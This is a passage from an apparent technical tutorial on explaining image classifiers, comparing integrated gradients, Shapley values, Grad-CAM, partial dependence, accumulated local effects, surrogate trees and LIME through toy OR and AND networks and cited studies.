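5. Check that the attributions add up to the score at the photograph minus the score at the baseline. If they don't, increase m.

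On the line from black to (1,1), both pixels equal α. The OR output is 2α until α reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each pixel's gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the pixel's change of 1 gives an attribution of 0.5. For the AND network, the gradient is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so the attribution is also 0.5.

With m = 25, the sums give each pixel 0.48 in the OR network and 0.52 in the AND network. The totals are 0.96 and 1.04, both within 5% of the exact answer, 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough for this accuracy.

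### Averaging over orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. With pixels as the players, the method puts the pixels into the image one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over all of them:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(pixels before i, plus i) − v(pixels before i)]

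Here v(S) is the output when only the pixels in S are present. If missing pixels count as black, the two-pixel networks give these results at (1,1):

| Order | OR: first pixel | OR: second pixel | AND: first pixel | AND: second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel, then second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second pixel, then first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each order is also a path from the baseline to the photograph that changes one pixel at a time. Shapley values average over all these paths, while integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two images, so the results can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line, the first input is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values split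 the credit equally because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

In practice, the methods differ in how much computation they need. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so going through them in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and nobody can try every order. SHAP software therefore estimates the Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, runs the model with random sets of features removed and fits a weighted linear model to the results, as LIME does. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every possible set were included.

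### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM divides credit among places in a late layer instead of among pixels. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map in that layer, the value at one place is

ReLU(Σₖ aₖ · Aᵏ at that place), where aₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all places

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each with two places. The first map has activations 4 and 0 and an average gradient of 0.5, and the second has activations 1 and 3 and an average gradient of −0.5. The weighted totals are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 at the first place and 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 at the second. The ReLU turns the negative total into 0, which leaves a grid of 1.5 and 0. Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph.

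Some networks end by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. In those networks, the totals before the ReLU add up to the class score minus its bias, so they do divide that part of the score among the places. In other networks, averaging the gradients can erase real effects. If a feature map has two places, both with activation 2 but with gradients of 1 and −1, the average gradient is 0 and the map contributes nothing, although one place was raising the score and the other lowering it. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 2 and −2.

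### Properties a division should have

Because nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, researchers often judge methods by axioms, properties that any reasonable division should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because the empirical tests they considered couldn't separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. Three axioms matter most:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
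- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature the function ignores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature has changed, that feature must receive the whole difference in the score. Sensitivity does not imply completeness. Completeness matters most when the score itself is used as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top class.

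| Method | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,1) | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Only if linear | No | Yes |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | Not with biases | Not with biases | No |
| DeepLIFT | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
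| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | No | No | No |

The sources disagree about parts of this table. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls LRP and DeepLIFT implementation invariant under their standard rules. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says they are not, following Sundararajan and colleagues, who give a pair of equivalent networks as a counterexample. The two versions of the OR network show that LRP's basic rule is not implementation invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues also credit LRP with sensitivity, but the basic rule fails sensitivity when the score comes from a bias.

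Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all these axioms, so the axioms don't determine a single method. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play the same role. Shapley values also have this property, since they average over many paths.

### Identical maps for different networks

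The best-behaved methods all give (0.5, 0.5) for both networks when the baseline is black. A viewer would see two equally bright pixels in each case, although the OR network needs only one of them and the AND network needs both.

This result follows from the axioms. In both networks the total to divide is 1 − 0 = 1, and the two pixels play the same role, so any method that is complete and treats them alike must give each pixel 0.5. The first pixel to turn white gets the credit in the OR network and the second gets it in the AND network, but averaging removes this difference.

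Newer ways of dividing the change along the path don't help. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that split each small change in the score according to the gradients at that point. Integrated gradients splits it roughly in proportion to the gradients, and another method, IDGI, splits it in proportion to their squares. In both networks, the two pixels have equal gradients at every point on the diagonal, so any rule in this family that treats the pixels alike gives each pixel 0.5.

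Integrated gradients gives credit to the OR network's pixels, which the plain gradient missed, but its scores no longer distinguish the two networks. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a function and still add no information beyond the prediction. Here, anyone who knew the outputs at (1,1) and at black, and that the pixels were interchangeable, could have worked out (0.5, 0.5) without running an attribution method.

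### What counts as absent

The black baseline stands for the absence of information, but it is also an ordinary image. In integrated gradients, a pixel that equals its baseline has a change of zero, so with a black baseline a black pixel always gets a score of zero. On the AND network at (1,0), only the black second pixel keeps the output at 0. A black baseline gives scores of (0, 0), while a white one gives (0, −1), which correctly attributes the low output to the black pixel.

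In a photograph of a black object, the heat map could leave out the object. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) describes a milder form of this bias, in which pixels far from the baseline's value tend to get too much credit and pixels close to it too little.

Ancona and colleagues call zero a reasonable baseline, "although arbitrary", because a network without biases outputs exactly zero for an all-zero input, and in practice the output is often near zero even with biases. Sundararajan and colleagues also want a baseline with a score near zero, but one that contains no signal. Otherwise the baseline could be a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until its elephant score was zero, and the attributions would reflect the microscope. They note that an image of random noise would also work, though a black image may give cleaner edges.

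*Best of both worlds* (2021) adds white, the dataset's average and its median to the list of uninformative baselines. A blurred copy of the photograph is another common choice. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes an input on the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided between classes, and cites neuroimaging work in which a zero baseline gave poor and unreliable results. This conflicts with the advice to seek a score near zero, because an undecided two-class network gives a probability of 0.5. With this baseline, the attributions explain what moved the classifier from undecided to its decision rather than what produced the whole score.

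With any constant baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to pixels of the baseline's colour. Expected gradients, a method from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), avoids this by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines from a dataset. The table shows the attributions for the white image (1,1) under several baselines.

| Baseline | OR network | AND network |
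|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| One white pixel (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| White (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average over the four black-and-white images | (0.125, 0.125) | (0.375, 0.375) |

Each of the ten results is complete for its own baseline. Three of the baselines distinguish the networks, but black, the usual default, doesn't. A user can therefore learn more from several baselines than from any single one, provided each map is labeled with its baseline.

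### The impossibility theorem

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions, but it doesn't ensure that they show what the network would do if the photograph changed, although people usually read them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this reading has no general justification for any attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

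The core of the argument needs only one pixel. Suppose its value is 0.5, the baseline is black, and the network is one of these three:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Attribution at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2x − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A complete method must give the pixel 0.5 in all three cases, because there is no other pixel to share the difference. Yet brightening the pixel raises one network's output, lowers another's and does not change the third's. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, where the same kind of function can be one term in a larger sum.

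Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test. A user looks at the attributions and decides between two hypotheses about how the network behaves near the input, such as whether it responds to a given feature. In the worst case, the rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss. For this to hold, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

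The theorem applies to two popular uses of attributions. One is recourse, where someone a model has turned down wants to know which feature to change. A large attribution doesn't guarantee that changing the feature would help. The other is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the notch in the retinal photographs. The model may rely on such a feature even if its attribution is small.

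The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) are therefore wrong to write, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, that it shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. In the example, the gradients are 1, 0 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of a small enough change.

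Like Geirhos and colleagues' proof about activation maximisation, this is a worst-case result. Attributions may still be informative about the networks people actually train, and they have exposed real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They suspected a flaw in the architecture, and by inspecting the network they confirmed that the cause was its failure to fully combine information about atoms and about pairs of atoms.

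Another reply is that attributions measure something narrower than people expect. Bordt and colleagues argue that no single statistic can answer every question about a function, so a paper should state which questions its method is designed to answer. Integrated gradients correctly reports how much of the change in score each pixel accounts for on one particular path. This defence is sound, but it removes most of a heat map's appeal, since few users want to know about a path from a black image. Users who want to know what happens when a feature changes can define the task precisely, change the feature and run the model repeatedly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

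### Later work on the axioms

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) questions the axioms themselves. It shows that when a network is nearly linear, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom stays close to the gradient multiplied by the change from the baseline, as long as small changes to the model can't greatly change its attributions. The bound on this gap grows with the network's curvature and the number of inputs, so it is loose for a large image. For a ReLU network, which bends sharply, the gap can be as large as the attribution itself. For the OR network at (1, 1), the gradient gives (0, 0) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5).

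Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop the other two axioms. They define attributions for the simplest functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build every other function from these. In one version with two pixels, a pixel's attribution is the average output when that pixel keeps its value and the other ranges from 0 to 1. At (1,1) this gives (1, 1) for the OR network, where one white pixel is enough, and (0.5, 0.5) for the AND network. The two maps now differ, but the OR network's attributions add up to 2, so they no longer divide the score.

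Others keep the axioms and look for a better path. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that once the path is fixed, the only way to divide the score that satisfies their axioms is to add up each pixel's gradient times its movement along the path. They therefore focus on choosing the path. They learn a flow that turns random noise into realistic images with as little movement as possible, and run it backwards from the photograph to find a starting point. In the ideal case this is integrated gradients with a baseline tailored to each photograph. They present the method as one principled option rather than the best, and someone still has to choose the noise distribution. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces the straight line, and notes that other paths keep the main axioms except possibly symmetry.

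Dividing the score is also harder when features depend on each other. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) assigns credit by following known causal links between features. It still satisfies completeness and implementation invariance, but some of its guarantees hold only under extra conditions on the causal links, and it fails one of the standard axioms.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about ranking features by their importance to a whole model, and checked the proof by computer. When features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature in order. Suppose two pixels always match in the training data. A network that reads only the first and a network that reads only the second are equally accurate, and retraining may produce either. A ranking that reflects the model must put the first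 pixel higher for one network and the second higher for the other. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% showed unstable rankings. They propose averaging the importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. The theorem doesn't cover a heat map of one photograph, but neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so retraining an image classifier could plausibly move credit between them.

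## Partial dependence curves and surrogate trees

Partial dependence curves and surrogate trees describe a whole model rather than its answer for one photograph. Both predate most methods that produce heat maps, and *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) still lists them among the main forms of explanation.

### Averaging over a dataset

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence to show how a model's output varies with one feature. It works on any model, including a neural network:

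1. Choose a feature and a value for it.
2. Give the feature that value in every row of the dataset, and leave the other features as they are.
3. Run the model on every row and average the outputs.
4. Repeat for other values, and plot the averages as a curve.

If v is the chosen value, cᵢ stands for the other features of row i, and N is the number of rows, the height of the curve at v is

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(v, cᵢ)

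In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts income from survey answers by shopping-mall customers. The curve for age rises to a peak at 45 to 54 and then falls. Friedman shows that such a curve fully describes a feature's role if the model adds the feature's effect to the effect of the other features, or multiplies the two. The income model is a sum of functions of single features, so its curves fully describe each feature's role.

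The OR and AND networks don't have this form. The table gives their outputs when the four black-and-white images are equally likely, along with those of a third network that subtracts the AND output from the OR output.

| Network | Second pixel | Output, first pixel black | Output, first pixel white |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Black | 0 | 1 |
| OR | White | 1 | 1 |
| OR | Average (partial dependence) | 0.5 | 1 |
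| AND | Black | 0 | 0 |
| AND | White | 0 | 1 |
| AND | Average (partial dependence) | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR minus AND | Black | 0 | 1 |
| OR minus AND | White | 1 | 0 |
| OR minus AND | Average (partial dependence) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The partial dependence on the first pixel rises from 0.5 to 1 for the OR network and from 0 to 0.5 for the AND network. The curves therefore distinguish two networks whose attribution maps were identical with a black baseline. But the curves differ only in height, so they become identical when each is shifted to average zero, as software often does and as Friedman did with the income data.

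### Effects that cancel out

The third network depends on both pixels, yet its partial dependence curve is flat. Whitening the first pixel raises the output when the second is black and lowers it when the second is white, and the two effects cancel.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) demonstrate the problem in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* with 1,000 simulated observations. The outcome rises with one feature at a slope of 5 when another feature is zero or positive, and falls equally steeply when that other feature is negative. They fitted a standard model to the data, and its partial dependence curve made the first feature look as if it hardly mattered.

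Their remedy is to draw a separate curve for each row of data instead of averaging. The partial dependence curve is the average of these individual curves. In the table, the rows for a black and a white second pixel are the individual curves. They show that the first pixel affects the OR network only when the second is black, and the AND network only when the second is white, which the averages hide.

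Hundreds of curves at different heights are hard to read, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them all to start from the same point. In their example, a model that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods, the partial dependence on the age of the houses was almost flat, but by the end the shifted curves differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that they differed because age tended to raise the predicted price where houses had many rooms and lower it where they had few.

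### Correlated features

Partial dependence has another weakness, which individual curves share. Suppose the two pixels always match in the data, so every image is (0,0) or (1,1). The OR and AND networks then give the same output for every image that occurs. Their curves still differ, because the averages include (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur. Training on such data doesn't determine how a network treats those two images, so the curves partly reflect behaviour that no user will see.

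One fix is to average only the rows in which the feature already has roughly the chosen value, but the curve then mixes in the effects of other features. If a network outputs the second pixel and the two pixels always match, this curve for the first pixel rises from 0 to 1, although the network ignores the first pixel.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoids both problems with accumulated local effects:

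1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, run the model twice, with the feature at the top and at the bottom of the interval, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its average is zero.

The height before the last shift is

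ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)]

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k, and nₖ is the number of rows in it. The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the second over the rows in each interval. Each row moves only a short distance, so it stays close to real data. The other features are the same in both runs, so their separate effects cancel in the subtraction.

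Apley tested the method on data in which the outcome was x1 + x2² plus noise and the two features were nearly equal. Apley trained a small neural network on 200 observations and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The accumulated curves were close to the true line and the true parabola every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. With 50 points on the curve, partial dependence also needs 25 times as many runs of the model as the newer method.

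This test compares the curves with the process that generated the data. A partial dependence curve can fail it and still correctly average the network's outputs, including those for unlikely inputs. Accumulated local effects seem better for studying realistic inputs, but partial dependence curves may be more useful for finding strange behaviour on unusual ones.

Suppose the two pixels always match but can take any shade of grey. With many narrow intervals, the OR network's accumulated curve rises by 0.5 while the pixels are darker than mid-grey, then stays level. The AND network's curve is level first, then rises by 0.5. Each rise equals the attribution from integrated gradients with a black baseline, because both methods add up the same slopes. But the curves also show where the rise happens, which distinguishes the two networks.

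Neither curve is enough when features interact strongly. For a model that multiplies two correlated features, partial dependence is flat and the accumulated curve is a parabola. Apley calls the debate over which is better "largely academic", since nobody should interpret single-feature curves alone in such a case. It helps to vary two features together and plot the output as a surface. Friedman did this for a model that predicts the titanium content of garnets from other chemicals. The output hardly depended on either gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, a pattern similar to the AND network's.

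The method is still developing: *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) extends it from curves to a measure of each feature's importance.

### What to vary in a photograph

What a pixel shows varies between photographs, whereas a survey variable such as age means the same thing in every row. The pixel in row 100 and column 50 may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so a partial dependence curve, which averages over photographs, has no clear meaning. Changing one pixel also usually has little effect, and because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the altered pixel would often look like a speck of dirt. A user would also need one curve for every pixel.

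Researchers therefore vary features that describe more than a single pixel. *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts* (2025), a study of brief radio signals from space, computes partial dependence on latent features, the numbers a network uses to summarise its input. These features have no names, so the study finds which physical measurements correlate most with each one.

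Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, vary properties that people can name, such as the colour of an animal's fur. They use an image-editing model to darken the fur in small steps and plot a classifier's output at each step. This gives an individual curve for one photograph, with fur colour as the variable instead of a column in a table.

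They trained three networks to distinguish cats from dogs, one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. In their example photograph of a dog, changing the fur colour flipped the predictions of both biased networks but not of the ordinary one. Changing the background's brightness flipped none of the predictions. LIME, the surrogate method described at the end of this section, highlighted the fur for the biased networks, but its maps didn't make clear how these networks differed from the ordinary one.

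Penzel and Denzler also summarise each curve by the average size of its slope, ignoring the sign so that a rise and a later fall can't cancel. This average was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The gap is small, so here the curves are far more informative than the summary. The summary worked better on networks that classify skin lesions. One ResNet18 was trained on data where coloured patches appeared only beside harmless moles, and another was trained without patches. Adding a patch to photographs of melanoma had almost nine times as much effect on the first network as on the second.

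The changes can be physical. Penzel and Denzler also photographed toy animals on a turntable and gave the pictures to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The pictures matched the correct animal best when taken from the side and worst when taken from the front or back.

These methods can test only properties that somebody has thought of, and the editing model may change more than it should. Penzel and Denzler document some failed edits and recommend looking at the edited images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent for more of the search. The agent can find a classifier's highest-scoring photographs, edit one aspect of an image at a time and record the change in score.

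### Growing a tree from a network's answers

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a leaf, which gives the output. A surrogate tree learns to reproduce a network's answers instead of the correct labels. The best-known early method is Trepan, from 1996, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe as using the network as an oracle, a source that can label any input:

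1. Run the network on the training examples and label each one with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where a new question could improve the imitation most, by multiplying the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those that the tree gets wrong.
4. Make artificial inputs that would reach this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples including the real ones, and let the network label them.
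5. Choose the question that best separates the network's classes, and add two new leaves.
6. Stop dividing a leaf when the network almost certainly gives nearly all of its inputs the same class.
7. Continue until no leaf needs dividing or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

Often, few training examples reach the lower questions in a tree, and the artificial inputs solve this problem. However, Trepan draws each feature's value separately, so, like partial dependence, it can produce combinations that never occur.

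Craven and Shavlik measure fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, and accuracy by comparing each with the correct labels. The ordinary tree in the table comes from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the correct labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
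| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the ordinary trees on all four tasks. They were also much smaller on the protein task, where they averaged 10 questions and the ordinary trees averaged 155. But on the promoter task, Trepan's tree disagreed with the network about one time in seven. It predicted the correct answer more often than it matched the network's answer, so it works better as a classifier than as an explanation of the network.

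### What fidelity leaves out

For black-and-white images, a tree with two levels of questions can reproduce either of the two-pixel networks exactly. The OR tree outputs 1 if the first pixel is white, and otherwise outputs 1 only if the second is white. The AND tree outputs 0 if the first pixel is black, and otherwise outputs 1 only if the second is white. Trepan can reproduce either network with one question, because it allows questions of the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", where m is 1 for the OR network and 2 for the AND network.

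A tree with one question about one pixel does worse. "Output 1 if the first pixel is white, and 0 otherwise" is wrong about the OR network at (0,1) and about the AND network at (1,0), so its fidelity to each is 75%. The tree imitates two different networks equally well, and it omits a pixel that both of them use. A tree with no questions does just as well on the OR network, since always answering 1 matches that network on three images out of four.

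*ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, gives the fidelity of each leaf, so a user can see which answers are close to guesses. In the one-question tree, the leaf for a white first pixel has a fidelity of 100% to the OR network and 50% to the AND network. The percentages are reversed for the other leaf.

Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. *AtomEx* (2026) builds a surrogate for a vision transformer, using scorecards instead of a tree, and reports that the surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of test images, most of which are unrelated to the class in question. On closely related classes, the surrogate accepted many images that the network rejected, for example because a basset's face resembles a beagle's. *AtomEx* points out that an explanation of such an answer describes the surrogate's mistake, not the network's decision.

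### Trees for handwritten digits

A question about a single pixel says little about a digit, so Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every question use the whole image. Each question has a filter w, with one weight per pixel, and a bias b. The tree is soft because an image goes right with a probability rather than a definite yes or no:

probability of going right = σ(w · x + b)

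The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

A soft tree with eight levels was 94.45% accurate when trained on the correct labels alone, and 96.76% accurate when trained on a mixture of the labels and a network's predictions. The network was 99.21% accurate, so the second tree made about four times as many errors, and it must have disagreed with the network on at least 2.45% of the digits. Frosst and Hinton don't report the tree's fidelity to the network, because they want the tree to replace the network as a model that people can read.

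The surrogate tree's readability depends on another set of images, because Frosst and Hinton display each filter as a picture. In a smaller tree, one of the last questions separates 3 from 8, and its filter responds to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. That filter is easy to understand, but the filters near the top have to separate larger groups of digits. To explain one prediction of the eight-level tree, a reader has to interpret eight such pictures in order.

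### The case against a single tree

A surrogate tree may become too large to read before it imitates the network well. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) limited its trees to ten levels because deeper ones become extremely hard to understand, but even ten levels allow 1,024 leaves. Friedman questions whether larger trees are interpretable and says that single trees are unstable, which is a reason for caution even with small ones.

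A surrogate tree can in principle imitate a network perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes measured fidelity from exact equivalence, which requires the same output for every possible input. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) achieves exact equivalence by turning each ReLU into a test of whether its input is above zero. Once the results of all the tests are fixed, the network is linear, so each leaf contains a linear formula.

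The tree for the OR network tests only whether x1 + x2 is less than 1. If so, the output is x1 + x2, and otherwise it is 1. This tree is exact for grey images too. But each extra ReLU can double the number of leaves, so five hidden neurons allow 32 leaves and 100 allow about 10³⁰. Each test can also involve every pixel. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand and that image networks may still be too large for the method.

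They therefore use the tree to calculate feature importances, which they call "ground truth" and which differ from those of LIME and SHAP. The tree is equivalent to the network, but they note that "importance" has several meanings. In the OR tree, the image (1,1) reaches a leaf whose formula is just 1. Neither pixel appears in that formula, so a measure based only on it would have the same saturation problem as the gradient.

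Single trees remain useful when the inputs have names. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained one on the decisions of a network that controls a power grid. The tree has 18 levels and 100 leaves, and its first split depends on how one particular element connects to the grid. It matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations, and agreement rose to 99.9% when they compared the top three choices. A larger surrogate isn't always better. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched the first choice only 63.3% of the time, and Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect this is because it averaged over inconsistent training labels.

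### LIME as a local surrogate

It is easier to imitate a network around one photograph than everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do this with LIME. Their definition allows the imitation to be a small tree, but the usual version is linear and has five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into segments, or super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
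2. Make many copies, each with a random set of segments greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the photograph.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which segments are present, using only a limited number of segments, such as ten.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

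Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists which segments z still has, f is the network, g is the linear model and π is the weight.

The weights LIME gives to altered copies of an image determine whether it can distinguish the AND network from the OR network. In this example, each pixel of the white image (1,1) is a segment, and black stands for missing. With equal weights, both networks get coefficients of 0.5 for each pixel. If each missing pixel halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are 1/3 for the OR network and 2/3 for the AND network. As the weight of altered copies shrinks further, the coefficients approach 0 for OR and 1 for AND, which are the scores from covering one pixel at a time.

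LIME's explanations also depend on how the image is divided into segments. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) notes that LIME's default algorithm, Quick-Shift, groups pixels by local similarity without identifying the objects. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), this can fail when an object is partly hidden or the image is noisy, and noise can change the size of the segments and so the areas that LIME marks as relevant. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw the segments by hand, which reduces the problem but may let them build their own expectations into the map.

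Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words for each prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words. The result may not carry over to photographs, where the segments are less natural units than words. They also admit that segments cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling every sepia photograph "retro". A linear model may also fit badly if the network is far from linear even near the photograph, so they suggest reporting how well it fits.

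For photographs, the explanations often show only the segments with positive coefficients and grey out the rest. This omits any segment that counted against the class, even though the fitted model has a coefficient for it.

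## Turning pixel scores into a heat map

Greying out LIME's negative segments is one of several choices involved in turning pixel scores into a heat map. People often leave these choices to the software's defaults. None of them involves running the network again, but they can change which parts of a photograph seem to matter.

### Three colours, one number

A heat map usually shows only one score per pixel, so software has to combine the scores for red, green and blue. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) tests four ways of combining them on networks that detect damaged barley grains. The table applies each way to the pixel from the earlier gradient map example, whose scores are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1.

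| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.03 |
| Largest score | 0.3 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | 0.34 |

The pixel counts slightly against the class under the first rule and in favour of it under the second. The last two rules can't produce a negative number. A good reason to add the three scores for integrated gradients is that only the sum preserves completeness.

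No rule was best for every method, but the root mean square generally agreed best with the areas a human annotator had marked. The choice of rule affected the plain gradient much more than it affected one version of LRP. Tětková and colleagues advise first choosing a rule based on what the map should mean, then looking for a method that works well with it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) instead reports each method with whichever rule gave it the highest result on each measure, so a user who sticks to one rule should expect somewhat worse results.

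### Positive and negative scores

Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, can draw all the scores, only the positive ones, only the negative ones, or their absolute values. Seldon says that Alibi, its similar library, draws absolute values by default. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark that compares methods across two types of network, also starts by taking absolute values. The resulting map does not show whether a pixel raised or lowered the class score, and taking absolute values can make maps of very different networks look alike.

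Smilkov and colleagues suggest dropping the sign of a gradient because it can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. Taking absolute values gave them clearer heat maps for everyday photographs, but they found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. The argument is weaker for attributions, whose sign shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score compared with the baseline.

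In their paper on visualisation, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that negative attributions arise in two ways. Some lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. Leaving these out loses little information. Occasionally, a whole feature counts against the class, and a map of only the positive attributions omits that evidence against the prediction. Because the two cases are hard to tell apart in advance, they recommend showing experts both signs first and dropping the negative ones only if they prove redundant.

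The best way to process the scores can vary even within one project. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares explanations of heart recordings. Absolute values worked best for scores on ordinary 12-lead recordings. When the researchers mapped those scores onto a 3D reconstruction, plain scaling worked best, and absolute values lowered a rank correlation to −0.07.

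### Scaling each image separately

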